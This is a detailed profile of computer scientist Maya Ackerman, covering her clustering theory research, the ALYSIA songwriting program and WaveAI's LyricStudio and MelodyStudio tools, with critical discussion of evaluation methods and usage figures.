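# Maya Ackerman's career in clustering theory, creative AI and WaveAI

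## Academic posts and the move from clustering to creative software

Maya Ackerman is a computer scientist at Santa Clara University in California and the chief executive and co-founder of WaveAI, a company that makes songwriting software. She researches clustering, the division of data into groups of similar items, and computational creativity, the study of software whose behaviour or output people would call creative. She publishes mostly under her full first name, Margareta, as she notes in *Refereed Publications* (2022), and goes by Maya nearly everywhere else.

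Ackerman's papers are indexed under two names, so a search for only one will miss some of her work. The computer science bibliography dblp lists her clustering papers, from 2008 to 2021, under *Margareta Ackerman*, while another author index lists four creativity papers from 2021 under *Maya Ackerman*.

### Degrees and posts

The dates below come from the curriculum vitae that Ackerman keeps on her website, with entries up to 2023.

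| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | University of Waterloo, Canada | B.Math, computer science and combinatorics and optimization |
| 2006–2007 | University of Waterloo | M.Math, computer science |
| 2008–2012 | University of Waterloo | PhD, computer science |
| 2012–2013 | Caltech | Postdoctoral fellow |
| 2013–2014 | University of California, San Diego | Postdoctoral fellow |
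| 2014–2016 | Florida State University | Assistant professor |
| 2016–2017 | San Jose State University | Assistant professor |
| 2017–2022 | Santa Clara University | Assistant professor |
| Since 2022 | Santa Clara University | Associate professor |
| Since 2017 | WaveAI | Chief executive and co-founder |

Santa Clara University's staff list, *Engineering Faculty*, lists the same three degree years and 2017 starting date. Shai Ben-David supervised her doctorate, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Margareta Ackerman*, and her dissertation is titled *Towards Theoretical Foundations of Clustering*.

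Recent pages confirm both of Ackerman's current posts, though the job titles vary. For a lecture in February 2026, the National Academy of Sciences' *Humble Creative Machines* introduced her as head of WaveAI and "Professor of AI" at Santa Clara. The second title describes her subject; her rank is associate professor, as given in the university's staff list and in *Maya Ackerman, Ph.D*, a biography from AI and Faith, which she joined as an adviser in December 2025. Some online biographies still call her an assistant professor, a rank she held until 2022. Santa Clara University's faculty profile, *Ackerman, Maya*, gives the correct rank, but the text below it is old and its list of courses stops in 2020.

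### Clustering, and the problem of limited memory

Clustering is useful where nobody has labelled the data in advance. In an undated research statement, Ackerman describes a project on the sounds of toothed whales and dolphins, with Marie Roch's team and a researcher at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. Training an ordinary classifier requires recordings already matched to species, which are scarce for many species. So the researchers tried to sort the sounds by species based only on how similar they were.

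A data set can have several sensible groupings. People with different purposes may want different groupings, and standard methods may group the same points very differently. Ackerman's doctoral work was about how to choose among these methods. Her postdoctoral work added the constraint that the data may not fit in memory.

During her postdoctoral years, Ackerman also published papers on search-query recommendation, evolutionary trees and the order of authors' names. Some of the work published then had begun at Waterloo (the first version of a paper on weighted clustering, for instance, dates from 2011). The clearest product of the San Diego year is a paper written with Sanjoy Dasgupta of that university. *Incremental Clustering* (Ackerman and Dasgupta, 2014) compares batch and incremental methods. A batch method has the whole data set available at once, while an incremental method receives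 the points one at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, so it must discard most of them. Companies that collect data on millions of users often have to use incremental methods. Before this paper, researchers had compared the kinds of groups that different methods find, but only for batch methods.

Their main test case is what they call a *nice* grouping, in which every point is closer to every member of its own group than to any point outside it. Picking any one point from each group and assigning every other point to the nearest of these reproduces the whole grouping. A batch method called single linkage, which starts with every point alone and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, finds the nice grouping whenever there is only one with the chosen number of groups.

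Ackerman and Dasgupta proved that no deterministic incremental method can match this. Their argument is about memory. A data set might contain a crowd of points, all at distance 1 from one another, and one isolated point at distance 2 from each of them. The nice split into two groups separates the isolated point from the crowd. If a new point arrives at distance 1 from every crowd member, the split is still nice. If the new point is at distance 2 from just one of them, the split is no longer nice, because those two points are as far from each other as from the isolated point.

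To tell the cases apart, a method must have kept track of whether that one crowd member appeared. With b bits of memory, it can be in at most 2^b states, and there are more possible crowds than that. Two crowds must therefore leave it in the same state, and some final point requires a different answer for each. The full proof uses two such arrangements, far apart, so that there is always exactly one correct division into three groups. In ordinary geometric space, the memory needed to give every crowd its own state grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

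One solution is to require cleaner data. A grouping is *perfect* if every distance within a group is smaller than every distance between groups. A very simple incremental method finds perfect groupings by holding k points, adding each new point as it arrives, and then dropping one of the two closest. With k + 1 points in k groups, at least two must share a group, so the closest pair always comes from the same group and the method never drops a group's only representative. But real data are seldom this clean, and even when they are, sequential k-means, one of the most popular incremental methods, can miss the perfect grouping. Ackerman and Dasgupta give a four-point example where it does so in every order of arrival.

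The better solution is to allow extra clusters. If the user accepts a *refinement*, a finer division in which every piece lies wholly inside one of the true groups, then an incremental method can handle any nice grouping into k groups by keeping 2^(k−1) representative points. It runs single linkage on the points it holds, and the merges form a tree in which each nice group is one branch. Cutting a tree into k branches never requires going more than k − 1 levels below the root, so the method needs to keep only one point for each branch down to that level.

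They also proved that no incremental method with the same guarantee can use fewer points. The number required is 4 for three groups, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty, which makes the approach less practical when there are many groups.

Random sampling uses far fewer resources, but it isn't certain to work. The method keeps ℓ points drawn at random from all those seen so far, and the chance of a correct refinement is at least 1 − k·e^(−βℓ), where β is the smallest group's share of the data. With twenty groups, the smallest holding 2% of the points, 400 samples give a better than 99% chance. The same bound holds for groupings that are not nice, as long as each group has a large enough central core (β is then the smallest core's share). Very small groups can still be missed, and in either version somebody has to decide afterwards which pieces belong together. The paper contains theorems but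 no experiments, so it doesn't show how often real data meet these conditions.

### Computational creativity and the change of field

By its standard definition, computational creativity concerns software that takes on some of the responsibility for a work and behaves in ways that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". The research centre CISUC at the University of Coimbra repeated this definition in its notice for the *14th International Conference on Computational Creativity* (2023). Under this definition, observers decide whether software is creative, regardless of how it works internally.

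Researchers in the field build two broad kinds of software. An autonomous creative system, such as a program that composes a chorale in the style of Bach, produces a complete work without a person making choices along the way. A co-creative system contributes ideas while a person also contributes and chooses. For example, a program might offer several melodies for a line of lyrics, and the songwriter picks one and changes it. The conference's call for papers, the Association for Computational Creativity's *Full Papers*, covers both kinds and refers to "varying degrees of creative autonomy", so the difference is a matter of degree. Most of Ackerman's later work is at the co-creative end.

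Ackerman writes on her website that she has researched generative AI since 2014, and further down the same page that she has been at the forefront of it since 2015. The dated record fits 2015 better. Her 2014 papers are on clustering, evolutionary trees and authorship order. In 2015 she taught a graduate course on clustering at Florida State and gave a conference talk in Bologna on open problems in the subject. The first sign of the new field comes in 2016, with a graduate course on computational creativity at Florida State and a first paper, *Interactive Augmented Reality for Dance* (Brockhoeft, Petuch and colleagues, 2016). Because a paper takes months to prepare, a start in 2015 is quite plausible. A start in 2014 is possible, but nothing in her listed papers, talks and courses for that year points to it.

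"Generative AI" is also a later label. The research statement has "computational media" and "computational creativity" for the same projects.

The dance paper came out of Ackerman's collaboration at Florida State with the choreographer Jennifer Petuch, the computer scientist Gary Tyson and several students. Stage productions already used projected scenery that seems to react to dancers, but a computing expert usually had to mediate between the dancers and the program, which put the technique out of reach of students and small companies. The group's system tracks dancers' bodies with infrared light and lets their movements trigger the projected effects, with no special costume. It is debatable whether the system is fully co-creative, since the dancer leads and the software mostly responds. Ackerman describes it as helping human creativity by giving dancers an interface natural to them.

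In a 2018 interview for The Women in Tech Show, *Computational Creativity with Maya Ackerman*, she gave a different origin for her interest: building a songwriting program, ALYSIA. The two accounts are compatible if she began the songwriting work well before the first ALYSIA paper appeared at the end of 2016.

The change was gradual. Her curriculum vitae lists 23 papers on creative systems from 2016 to 2023, including one on conceptual art that she filed under machine learning, and six on clustering from the same years. Two of the six, both published in 2019 with Andreas Adolfsson and Naomi Brownstein, belong to a project on how to check whether a data set contains any groups before trying to find them. The last, from 2021, appears to be the journal version of a 2012 conference paper by the same four authors. Her new clustering research therefore seems to end around 2019, and the later date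 in bibliographies seems to reflect journal delays more than new work.

### Teaching and service

Ackerman's teaching shifted to computational creativity faster than her papers did. After the 2015 clustering course, she taught no other devoted to that subject. She taught computational creativity at San Jose State in 2016 and 2017, then repeatedly at Santa Clara from 2019. The flyer, San Jose State University's *CS 185C* (2017), advertised a course on computers as "autonomous creators and co-creators with humans". Under the syllabus for another section, *CS185C, Computational Creativity, Section 4* (2017), students wrote programs that posted creative text and images to Twitter, then one that turned a work in one art form into another, such as a story into a picture. Nearly half the grade came from a final project, in which students from different disciplines were paired to build their own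 creative system. Only one class on the schedule, in March, covered her earlier subject, with an introduction to clustering algorithms.

The same year, she and seven other researchers published *Teaching Computational Creativity*, a set of modules for people designing courses on the subject. It was runner-up for best paper at the field's annual conference.

Most of her service has also been at that conference. When it met at Waterloo in June 2023, she was one of three programme chairs, who run the selection of papers. The others were Alison Pease of the University of Dundee and João Miguel Cunha of Coimbra. The general chair was Dan Brown of Waterloo, with whom she had written on evolutionary trees a decade earlier. The four edited the proceedings, according to dblp's *14th ICCC 2023* (2023). She also moderated the industry panel. The Association for Computational Creativity's *Recent Posts*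 lists her WaveAI co-founder David Loker among the speakers.

Ackerman says she served from 2020 to 2023 on the Association for Computational Creativity's steering committee, which also oversees the conference. By 2026 the association's *About* page listed her on its three-person supervisory board instead. She is an associate editor of the *Journal of Computational Creativity*. In machine learning, she co-organised a workshop on principled approaches to clustering in 2009, while a doctoral student, and has sat on the programme committees of several of the field's main conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML.

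## The doctoral work on choosing a clustering method

Most people who use clustering have no principled way to choose a method. In her thesis, *Towards Theoretical Foundations of Clustering* (2012), Ackerman objected that users tend to choose by running time and the price of the software, neither of which has any bearing on the resulting groups. Her supervisor, Ben-David, was still making the same complaint in a 2016 lecture, *How far are we from a satisfactory theory of Clustering?*, where he listed "It worked for my friend" among users' actual reasons. He compared them to a sick traveller in a Beijing pharmacy who can't read Chinese and picks a medicine by its price and the colours of the package.

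Ackerman's remedy was to prove, for each method, which properties describe how its output depends on its input. For example, a method may leave the division unchanged when the groups are moved further apart. Users who know their application could decide which properties they need, then look up which methods have them. Ackerman discovered late in her work that the statisticians Lloyd Fisher and John Van Ness had proposed something similar in 1971, but several of their properties only make sense for points in ordinary geometric space, while hers need only a table of distances.

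Most of the chapters began as conference papers that Ackerman wrote with Ben-David. David Loker, who later co-founded WaveAI with her, was also a co-author on several. The University of Waterloo's *Theoretical Foundations of Clustering* page lists the papers.

### Kleinberg's theorem and the reply to it

Many researchers believed that a general theory of clustering was impossible, because of a result by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered clustering functions, rules that take a set of points and the distances between them and return one division into groups. The function itself settles how many groups there are. He proposed three axioms:

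- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the division unchanged.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances inside the returned groups and stretching distances between them leaves the division unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible division of the points, some choice of distances makes the function return it.

Each sounds harmless, but no clustering function satisfies all three.

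Ackerman's thesis contains a short proof of a slightly stronger result, which needs only the half of consistency about stretching distances between groups. By richness, some set of distances, A, makes the function put every point in a group of its own, and another set, B, makes it return a different division. If we multiply all the distances in B by a large enough number, each becomes at least as long as the longest distance in A. By scale invariance, the function still returns B's division. But the enlarged B is also A with its distances stretched, and in A every distance runs between groups. So by consistency the function must still put every point in its own group, which is a contradiction. A mirror-image argument, starting from the division with all points in one group, works for the shrinking half.

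In reply, Ackerman applied the axioms to clustering-quality measures, which take a data set and a division of it and return a score. She had begun studying such measures in her master's thesis, *A Theoretical Study of Clusterability and Clustering Quality*, and published the axioms with Ben-David in 2008. Scale invariance carries over directly. Richness now means that any division, except the two trivial ones (all points together, or every point alone), can get the best score under some choice of distances. Consistency changes the most. It now requires that shrinking distances within a division's groups and stretching those between them not lower the division's score.

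These three requirements are compatible, because Dunn's index satisfies them all. It is the smallest distance between points in different groups, divided by the largest distance between points in the same group. Multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the index, since the number cancels. Stretching distances between groups or shrinking distances within them can't lower the index, because the top of the fraction can't decrease and the bottom can't increase. For richness, suppose that all distances within the groups of some non-trivial division are 1 and all others are 2. That division scores 2, while any other non-trivial division scores at most 1, because it has either a distance of 2 within a group or a distance of 1 between groups.

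The two versions of consistency differ for the points 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, 30 and 31 on a line. Divided into four neighbouring pairs, the points have a Dunn score of 9/1 = 9, the best possible. Divided into two groups of four, they score 9/11 = 0.82. If the last four points move 1,000 further away, the pairs still score 9, but the two groups of four score 1009/11 = 91.7. The move only stretched distances between points in different pairs, so under Kleinberg's axiom a function that returned the pairs before must return them again. A function that always returns the division with the best Dunn score would break that axiom by switching to two groups. The Dunn score still meets the restated axiom here, because that axiom requires only that the pairs score no worse than before.

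Like Dunn's index, the two measures that did best in Glenn Milligan's 1981 comparison of thirty, Gamma and the C-index, satisfy the restated axioms. K-means divides points into k groups to minimise the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their groups. That total does not satisfy the axioms, because it depends on the units, and even after a correction for units, some finer division always has a smaller total than a coarser one. It can therefore only compare divisions with the same number of groups.

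The reply does not contradict Kleinberg's theorem, and the thesis even strengthens it. The reply does refute the popular reading of the theorem, that nobody can say what clustering is. Kleinberg's own abstract is more modest and presents the result as a way to expose trade-offs in methods such as single linkage and k-means. But a user usually wants a division of the data, and picking the one that scores best on a quality measure is itself a clustering function, so the conflict between Kleinberg's axioms returns. Ackerman accepts this, and lists finding a consistent set of axioms that would define clustering functions as an open problem.

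Another way to avoid the problem is to let the user fix the number of groups in advance. Single linkage then satisfies scale invariance, consistency and a version of richness restricted to that number of groups. In the example, a user who asks for four groups can ignore the better-scoring division into two.

Later researchers have mostly blamed consistency. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) extends the impossibility to networks, where only some pairs of points have a link, and offers a new consistency axiom. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, describe a fault opposite to the one in the example. Shrinking the distances inside a group can create tight subgroups, which can make a finer division look better than the original. A tree of nested groups can show both levels at once,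 unlike a single division. They prove that tree versions of the three axioms are compatible and that infinitely many methods satisfy them.

### What sets linkage-based methods apart

Single linkage belongs to the family of linkage-based clustering methods. These methods all repeatedly merge the closest groups, but they measure closeness differently. Single linkage uses the shortest distance between members of the two groups, complete linkage the longest and average linkage the mean. Ackerman, Ben-David and Loker found a way to define the family solely by how its methods behave, without referring to the merging procedure.

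Their theorem covers methods that return a requested number of groups, k, and whose output depends on neither the units nor the names of the points. Such a method is linkage-based exactly when it has four properties:

- **Outer consistency:** stretching distances between the returned groups, and leaving those inside them alone, doesn't change the division.
- **Locality:** if the user keeps only some of the returned groups and reruns the method on their points, asking for that many groups, the same groups come back.
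- **Outer richness:** given any separate sets of points with fixed internal distances, there is a way to set the distances between the sets so that the method returns each set as a group.
- **Refinement preservation:** asking for more groups only splits existing ones.

The measure of distance between two groups must also meet some mild conditions: it can depend only on the distances among the points in the two groups, it can't fall when the groups move apart, and it must be possible to make any two groups as distant as one likes. All three standard versions meet these conditions.

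The harder half of the proof starts with a method that has the four properties and reconstructs a measure of closeness from its output. Because of refinement preservation, going from k + 1 groups to k always merges exactly two. The proof compares competing pairs by which merges first, then uses the other properties to show that these comparisons never run in a circle, with one pair before a second, the second before a third and the third before the first. Every pair of groups can therefore be given a number that respects the order of merging, and those numbers are the measure of closeness.

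K-means has the first three properties and lacks only refinement preservation. For example, it splits the points 1, 3, 4 and 6 into two groups as {1, 3} and {4, 6}, with a total squared error of 4. It splits them into three groups as {1}, {3, 4} and {6}, with a total squared error of 0.5. So 3 and 4 are apart in the two-group division but together in the three-group one, which can't happen with a linkage-based method.

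Ackerman and Ben-David later proved a version for hierarchical methods, which return a tree of nested groups. If the method is scale-invariant, unaffected by names and rich, the only other conditions needed are locality and outer consistency. Outer consistency applies here to the divisions made by cutting the tree at the level of one of its groups.

This excludes bisecting k-means, which builds a tree from the top down by splitting each group in two with k-means. On the same four points, its first split gives {1, 3} and {4, 6}. Without the point 6, the first split gives {1} and {3, 4}. This breaks locality, because the group {1, 3} disappears even though 6 was never in it. The difference matters in fields such as evolutionary biology, where removing one species from the data shouldn't change how the others are related.

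### When a few added points change everything

Ackerman acknowledges that none of this explains why k-means is so popular. She therefore looked at what happens when someone adds a few points to the data, perhaps choosing them to do the most damage. If the added points radically change how the original points are grouped, she calls them an oligarchy.

For k-means, the theorem gives an upper limit on δ, the share of pairs of original points that go from together to apart or the reverse:

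δ ≤ (8/α²) · (1 + |O| / (|Y|·s²)) + 2kβ²

Here |Y| is the number of original points and |O| the number added. The original points must have a division into k groups in which every distance between groups is more than α times every distance within them. No group holds more than a share β of the points, and s is the largest distance inside any group. The units are such that no two points in the whole data set, including the added ones, are more than 1 apart. (For the related methods k-medians and k-medoids, 4/α replaces 8/α² and s replaces s².)

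For 20 equal groups, with α = 10 and s = 0.05, adding one point for every thousand gives a limit of about 21% of pairs.

Linkage-based methods have no such protection. The proof applies to single, average and complete linkage, and it needs only k − 1 added points, however large the original data set. These points lie further from one another, and from all the original points, than α times the greatest distance in the original data. The most clearly separated division into k groups then puts all the original points in one group and each added point in its own, and these methods always find it. If the original data formed 20 equal groups, 19 added points would merge them all into one, putting together the roughly 95% of original pairs that had been in different groups.

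K-means and linkage do differ here, but the k-means guarantee is weaker than it looks. With k equal groups, the last term alone is 2/k, or 10% of pairs when k is 20. Only about 5% of pairs are together in a division into 20 equal groups, so even two unrelated divisions of this kind disagree on at most about 10% of pairs. The theorem therefore rules out the wholesale merging seen with linkage, but not a reshuffling of the points into 20 different groups of the same size.

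The limit on distances matters too. An earlier analysis by Christian Hennig allowed added points at any distance, and there k-means was as vulnerable as the other methods. Likewise, if the added points in the example lie ten times further out, s falls to 0.005 after rescaling and the formula's limit rises above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Finding the lowest k-means cost is usually too slow, so people use Lloyd's method, which starts from k provisional centres and repeatedly reassigns points and recalculates the centres. Sivan Sabato, a co-author on the oligarchy work, proved a similar guarantee for repeated runs from random starting points. It requires α to be at least 3 and the smallest group to be large enough relative to the number of added points. With equal groups and few added points, the guarantee holds with 95% certainty after about 75 runs for three groups, but about 1.8 billion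 for twenty, though far fewer may be enough in practice. With three groups, the limit on changed pairs is at least 67%, so the guarantee needs few runs only when it rules out very little. If Lloyd's method instead starts from centres chosen to be far apart, it is as vulnerable as linkage.

Resistance to oligarchies isn't always desirable. It makes sense for survey data with some false answers, or for finding large groups of customers. But a town placing fire stations so that no house is too far from one should let a few remote houses change the plan.

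### Properties that a user can recognise

Nine years after the thesis, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) acknowledged in *Weighted Clustering* that the programme had helped little with choosing a method. Nearly all the properties proposed so far favoured linkage-based methods, especially single linkage, which often does badly in practice. Judging by those properties, they wrote, "there is never a reason to choose" k-means. The newer axioms for trees also favour single linkage. Kuroda and colleagues tested classic linkage methods in versions that can merge more than two groups at once, and found that single linkage satisfies the axioms while complete linkage, average linkage and several others fail.

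The 2021 paper replaces the list with one question: should duplicates in the data affect the result? The answer points to one of three categories:

- **Weight-sensitive:** on every data set, some pattern of duplicates changes the result. K-means and bisecting k-means are examples.
- **Weight-robust:** duplicates never change the result. This holds for single and complete linkage.
- **Weight-considering:** duplicates matter on some data sets and not on others, as with average linkage.

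K-means is sensitive to duplicates because its penalty for keeping two points together grows with the number of copies of each, so with enough copies it will always separate them. Average linkage ignores duplicates exactly when the data have a tree in which every division is "nice" as the incremental clustering paper defines it. This also explains the oligarchy results, in which a few well-placed points can change the output of linkage algorithms, but changing the output of k-means takes many.

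A practitioner can answer the question about duplicates without knowing theory. A company looking for common types of customer probably wants large numbers of similar people to count, which suggests k-means. A charity with a handful of very large donors may not want this, because k-means could absorb those donors into a bigger group. In the project on toothed whales, the number of recorded clicks has nothing to do with which species exist, so the researchers chose average linkage.

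The duplicates question is a better guide than locality or outer richness, but it doesn't help someone who answers "no" choose between single, complete and average linkage. Ben-David says single linkage focuses on keeping similar points together, while complete linkage focuses on keeping dissimilar ones apart. Ackerman and colleagues say the question isn't a complete solution, and they suggest that users who can't answer it try methods from different categories.

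There is also little evidence that it leads to better choices. The authors point out that their categories match existing habits, such as biologists' preference for average linkage and marketers' for k-means. But those habits predate the categories, and the paper doesn't test whether people who ask the question end up with more useful groups. It also doesn't compare average linkage with k-means on the whale recordings.

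In 2016 Ben-David said the main challenge for this approach was finding properties that make sense to a clustering "customer". The conference version of the weighted paper had come out four years earlier, so he presumably didn't think it had solved the problem. He also described an alternative, in which users say that certain pairs of points belong together or apart, or comment on a small sample of groups. Researchers also had some theory for that, but no efficient algorithms and no experience with real users and real data.

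## From the ALYSIA songwriting program to WaveAI's products

Ackerman, a trained singer and pianist, built her first songwriting program because she often got stuck when she tried to write songs, as she explained in early 2023 in Music Business Worldwide's *As ChatGPT sets the internet aflame*. The program, ALYSIA (Automated LYrical Song-wrIting Application), suggests melodies for existing lyrics. David Loker, her co-author on several clustering papers, programmed the prototype. *Algorithmic Songwriting with ALYSIA* (Ackerman and Loker, 2016) describes how it worked and presents three songs the pair made with it.

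### How ALYSIA suggests a melody

The user enters the lyrics one line at a time. ALYSIA gives each syllable one note and predicts the note's length and then its scale degree. The scale degree is the note's position in the scale, from 1 to 7, with a sharp or flat where needed.

Each prediction comes from a random forest, a set of many decision trees that are each trained on a different sample of the data. A decision tree sorts notes by a series of tests, such as whether the note falls on a strong beat. The forest combines the trees' votes into a probability for every possible length or scale degree.

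Some of the inputs to the vote are musical, such as the key, the strength of the beat, and the lengths and scale degrees of the previous five notes. The rest come from the words and include whether a syllable begins or ends its word, how strongly the word is stressed and how rare it is. Rarity is 2(1 − log₁₀(f)/7), where f is how often the word occurs in a standard collection of English texts. A word that occurs 10 times scores 1.71, and one that occurs 10,000 times scores 0.86.

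Earlier songwriting programs mostly used Markov chains, which choose each note according to what usually followed the notes before it. Ackerman and Loker objected that these chains ignore context. The usual continuation of the same opening note may differ between C major and another key, and a random forest can learn the difference if the key is among its inputs. Their results partly supported the objection. Beat strength was the most important input for rhythm, but the previous five scale degrees were among the most important inputs to both models, which explains why Markov chains work fairly well.

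ALYSIA draws notes at random from the probabilities, so it sometimes chooses a less likely note. A setting called explore/exploit controls how many draws it makes. ALYSIA then chooses the note drawn most often, or the one with the higher probability if there's a tie. Suppose one note has a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative has 0.3. With one draw, ALYSIA chooses the more likely note 70% of the time. With two draws, it chooses the other note only if that note comes up twice, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so it chooses the more likely note 91% of the time. With four draws, it does so about 92% of the time.

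Ackerman and Loker describe higher settings as relying more heavily on the model, but that reliance doesn't increase steadily. In an example with two possible notes, three draws can't end in a tie, so the likelier note must come up at least twice to be chosen, which happens only 78% of the time. Moving the setting from two to three makes the melodies more adventurous in this case.

The user then chooses and combines the melodies. Ackerman and Loker usually asked for 15 to 30 melodies per line, kept three to ten, and looked for a combination that worked as a song. Even a four-line verse then has 81 to 10,000 possible combinations, so they found it quickest to start with one or two especially good lines and fit the others around them.

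They also looked for melodies that suited the meaning of the words. In one song, ALYSIA put the phrase "went wrong" on low notes, which they found appropriately dark. But none of the program's inputs represents what a word means, so the match was probably luck.

### How well the prototype worked

The two models learned from 24 pop songs, which supplied 12,358 notes with 59 features each. Each song needed a digital score with the lyrics matched to the vocal line, and such scores are much harder to find than recordings. Ackerman and Loker used 75% of the notes for training and the rest for testing. ALYSIA predicted the correct length for 86.79% of the test notes and the correct scale degree for 72.28%.

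The paper includes no simple baseline, but one can be calculated from its error tables. In the rhythm table, 1,239 of the 2,595 notes were eighth notes, and in the scale-degree table, 619 of the 2,597 notes were on the first degree of the scale. Always guessing the most common answer would therefore score about 48% for rhythm and 24% for scale degree. ALYSIA did much better, though mostly on common notes. It got 95% of the eighth notes right but fewer than half of the dotted quarter notes.

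The test was easier than it should have been because Ackerman and Loker split the data by note rather than by song. Pop songs repeat passages. If a chorus occurs three times with the same words and melody, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the two other copies of a test note is in the training data. The models could score well by memorizing the song. Testing them on whole songs left out of the training data would have measured how well they handle unfamiliar songs, and the accuracy would probably have been lower.

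The test also differs from normal use because ALYSIA is given the five real notes before each note it predicts. In a new song, it works from its own earlier output, so one odd note can affect the next few. Accuracy is also only a rough guide to the quality of a songwriting aid, since a program that scored 100% on existing songs might suggest nothing new.

The songs are more direct evidence. For the first, *Why Do I Still Miss You*, Ackerman and Loker used a single draw per note. The rhythms were too varied, so the two adjusted some by hand. For the other two songs, they used four draws for rhythm and two for scale degree, and left the rhythms unchanged. One, *Everywhere*, took about two hours to write. The other set the 1917 lyrics of *I'm Always Chasing Rainbows* to a new pop melody.

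According to the paper, the authors and "many others" informally judged the first song to be as good as songs written entirely by people. The paper contains no formal listener study, though the authors planned some. One of the authors, a professionally trained singer, performed and produced that song, which makes it hard to know how much of the good impression came from the melody. The songs do show that somebody who couldn't write songs unaided could finish one with ALYSIA's help.

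ALYSIA had no programmed rules of pop music, so Ackerman and Loker expected the method to work for other genres. In Super Data Science's podcast interview *Creative Machines* (2025), Ackerman gave the example of a friend who wanted to write an Italian aria but played no instrument and spoke no Italian. Her team trained a small system on works by Puccini, and after a couple of months of choosing among its short melodies, he had an aria about a *World of Warcraft* character riding a dragon.

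### From prototype to company

Ackerman said in the same interview that WaveAI opened in late 2017. Its founders were Ackerman, Loker and Christopher Cassion. Cassion was also the first author of a paper with Ackerman and Jordanous. *The Humble Creative Machine* gave a name to software meant to develop its user's creativity more than to demonstrate its own.

The company turned ALYSIA into a phone app that did far more than the prototype. Cheatley, Ackerman and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Creative Songwriting for Bereavement Support*, described how it worked by then:

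1. The user picks a backing track in one of five genres: rock, pop, R&B, country or jazz.
2. The user enters topics or chooses from a list with entries such as "love" and "anger".
3. The app suggests lyrics line by line, and the user accepts, edits or replaces them.
4. It suggests melodies that fit both the words and the backing track, which the user can also edit or replace.
5. The user records the song or has one of the app's two artificial voices sing it.

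Unlike the prototype, which needed finished lyrics, the app could help someone who had only a topic. Ackerman said in Loudest's *In Conversation with Dr Maya Ackerman, creator of ALYSIA app* that the company aimed it mainly at people aged 13 to 21. Users had made over 30,000 songs with it by 2020. One of the three participants in the bereavement study took all his lyrics from the app's suggestions and found them helpful, but felt limited by the choice of backing tracks.

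### LyricStudio and MelodyStudio

LyricStudio helps people write lyrics. Ackerman calls it WaveAI's third product and the one that succeeded. A 2022 trade report, *AI Songwriting Assistant LyricStudio Has Collaborated on More Than a Million Songs*, calls it the company's first project, but the ALYSIA app came earlier. According to the company's press release, WaveAI (2022), LyricStudio was less than two years old in July 2022, so it dates from no earlier than the second half of 2020.

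Most of LyricStudio's screen is an empty text box. The writer chooses a genre or a few topics, and suggested lines appear on the right. The writer can use a line, change it, or ignore it and type something else, and the next suggestions take the new text into account. NVIDIA's *Sing It, Sister! Maya Ackerman on LyricStudio, an AI-Based Writing Assistant* also mentions a control for the number of syllables per line and a "wackiness slider" that makes the suggestions stranger or keeps them closer to the surrounding text, much as the explore/exploit setting did for melodies.

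Little is public about the software behind the suggestions. Another NVIDIA page, *LyricStudio*, describes a group of machine learning models designed for lyrics, some specifically for rap. By 2025 Ackerman was describing a specialised large language model (a program that learns from text which words are likely to come next) that she said the company had built "from scratch". That suggests WaveAI didn't adapt somebody else's model. But she didn't give the model's size, say which lyrics it learned from or compare its suggestions with those of a general chatbot.

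Ackerman argues for a specialised model because chatbots such as ChatGPT tend to give the safe, expected answer. A songwriter who is stuck may want several unusual ones. Her argument is plausible, but a chatbot will also produce twenty strange lines on request. A blind test could show whether LyricStudio's are better.

Ackerman told Music Business Worldwide that LyricStudio is deliberately unable to write a complete lyric by itself, so a person has to keep choosing from its suggestions. That person could still contribute little by accepting one suggestion after another. In her experience, though, people write a good deal themselves, and she says that using the software makes them better at writing without it.

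WaveAI charges for subscriptions but takes no royalties or writing credit. When the interviewer compared this to hiring a ghostwriter and hiding it, Ackerman replied that a ghostwriter needs to earn a living, while a machine can produce ideas for millions of people all day. In November 2025 the podcast's host, Jon Krohn, found a free version and paid plans from $3 to $10 a month.

MelodyStudio, which was still in testing in early 2023, addresses the other half of the original problem by suggesting chords and vocal melodies. The result is a lead sheet, a page with the tune and chords that musicians can play from. According to Ackerman, some users rely on it for every line, while others take one short phrase and write the rest themselves. She traces both products to the research project that produced ALYSIA.

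### How many people use the products

All the large usage figures come from WaveAI or from people repeating its claims. In July 2022 the company announced that users had created over one million songs with LyricStudio, and put the number of users in the "hundreds of thousands". Early in 2023 Music Business Worldwide reported more than a million songs and more than a million users. A week later, a publicity text from Trendsetter Marketing claimed "millions of users", while a 2023 speaker biography from AWE, a technology conference, gave over a million. An undated profile, *Using Artificial Intelligence for Music Creation*, gives two million songs. Krohn said in November 2025 that "millions of people" used LyricStudio and MelodyStudio.

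These figures probably count everyone who has ever signed up, and none of the sources explains what counts as a song. If the early 2023 figures are right, there was roughly one song per user. Some people clearly wrote many, so a large share of users must have finished one song or none. Ackerman describes this as the usual weakness of generative AI products, which people enjoy once or twice and then abandon. She thinks people return when they feel they are contributing something, but WaveAI's totals can't show whether LyricStudio's users return.

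The only outside figure is much smaller. AIChief, a directory of AI tools, estimated about 168,000 visits to LyricStudio in April 2026, down 8% from March. The estimate isn't very reliable, because the same table lists exactly 140.9 million visits for each of two unrelated tools. Even if it is correct, LyricStudio could still have had millions of sign-ups over more than five years, but only a small fraction of those people would visit in a typical month.

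WaveAI also says that at least 15% of LyricStudio's users are professional musicians. The tool's best-known success is *DIY 2*, an album for which the rapper Curtiss King used LyricStudio. Trendsetter Marketing says the album topped the iTunes hip-hop chart in August 2022, while Music Business Worldwide refers to the US iTunes chart in general. The hip-hop chart is more likely to be right, because a publicist has no reason to understate a success. The iTunes charts rank purchases from Apple's download shop and leave out streaming, which is how most people listen to music.

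The claim grew as others repeated it. By 2023 AWE's biography credited LyricStudio with "#1 chart-topping hits", in the plural, but King's album is the only one named in any of these sources. The sources don't specify how much of the album's lyrics came from LyricStudio's suggestions. Ackerman also said that people at Universal Music use WaveAI's software, but she named no songs, and individual employees may use it without the record company having any agreement with WaveAI.

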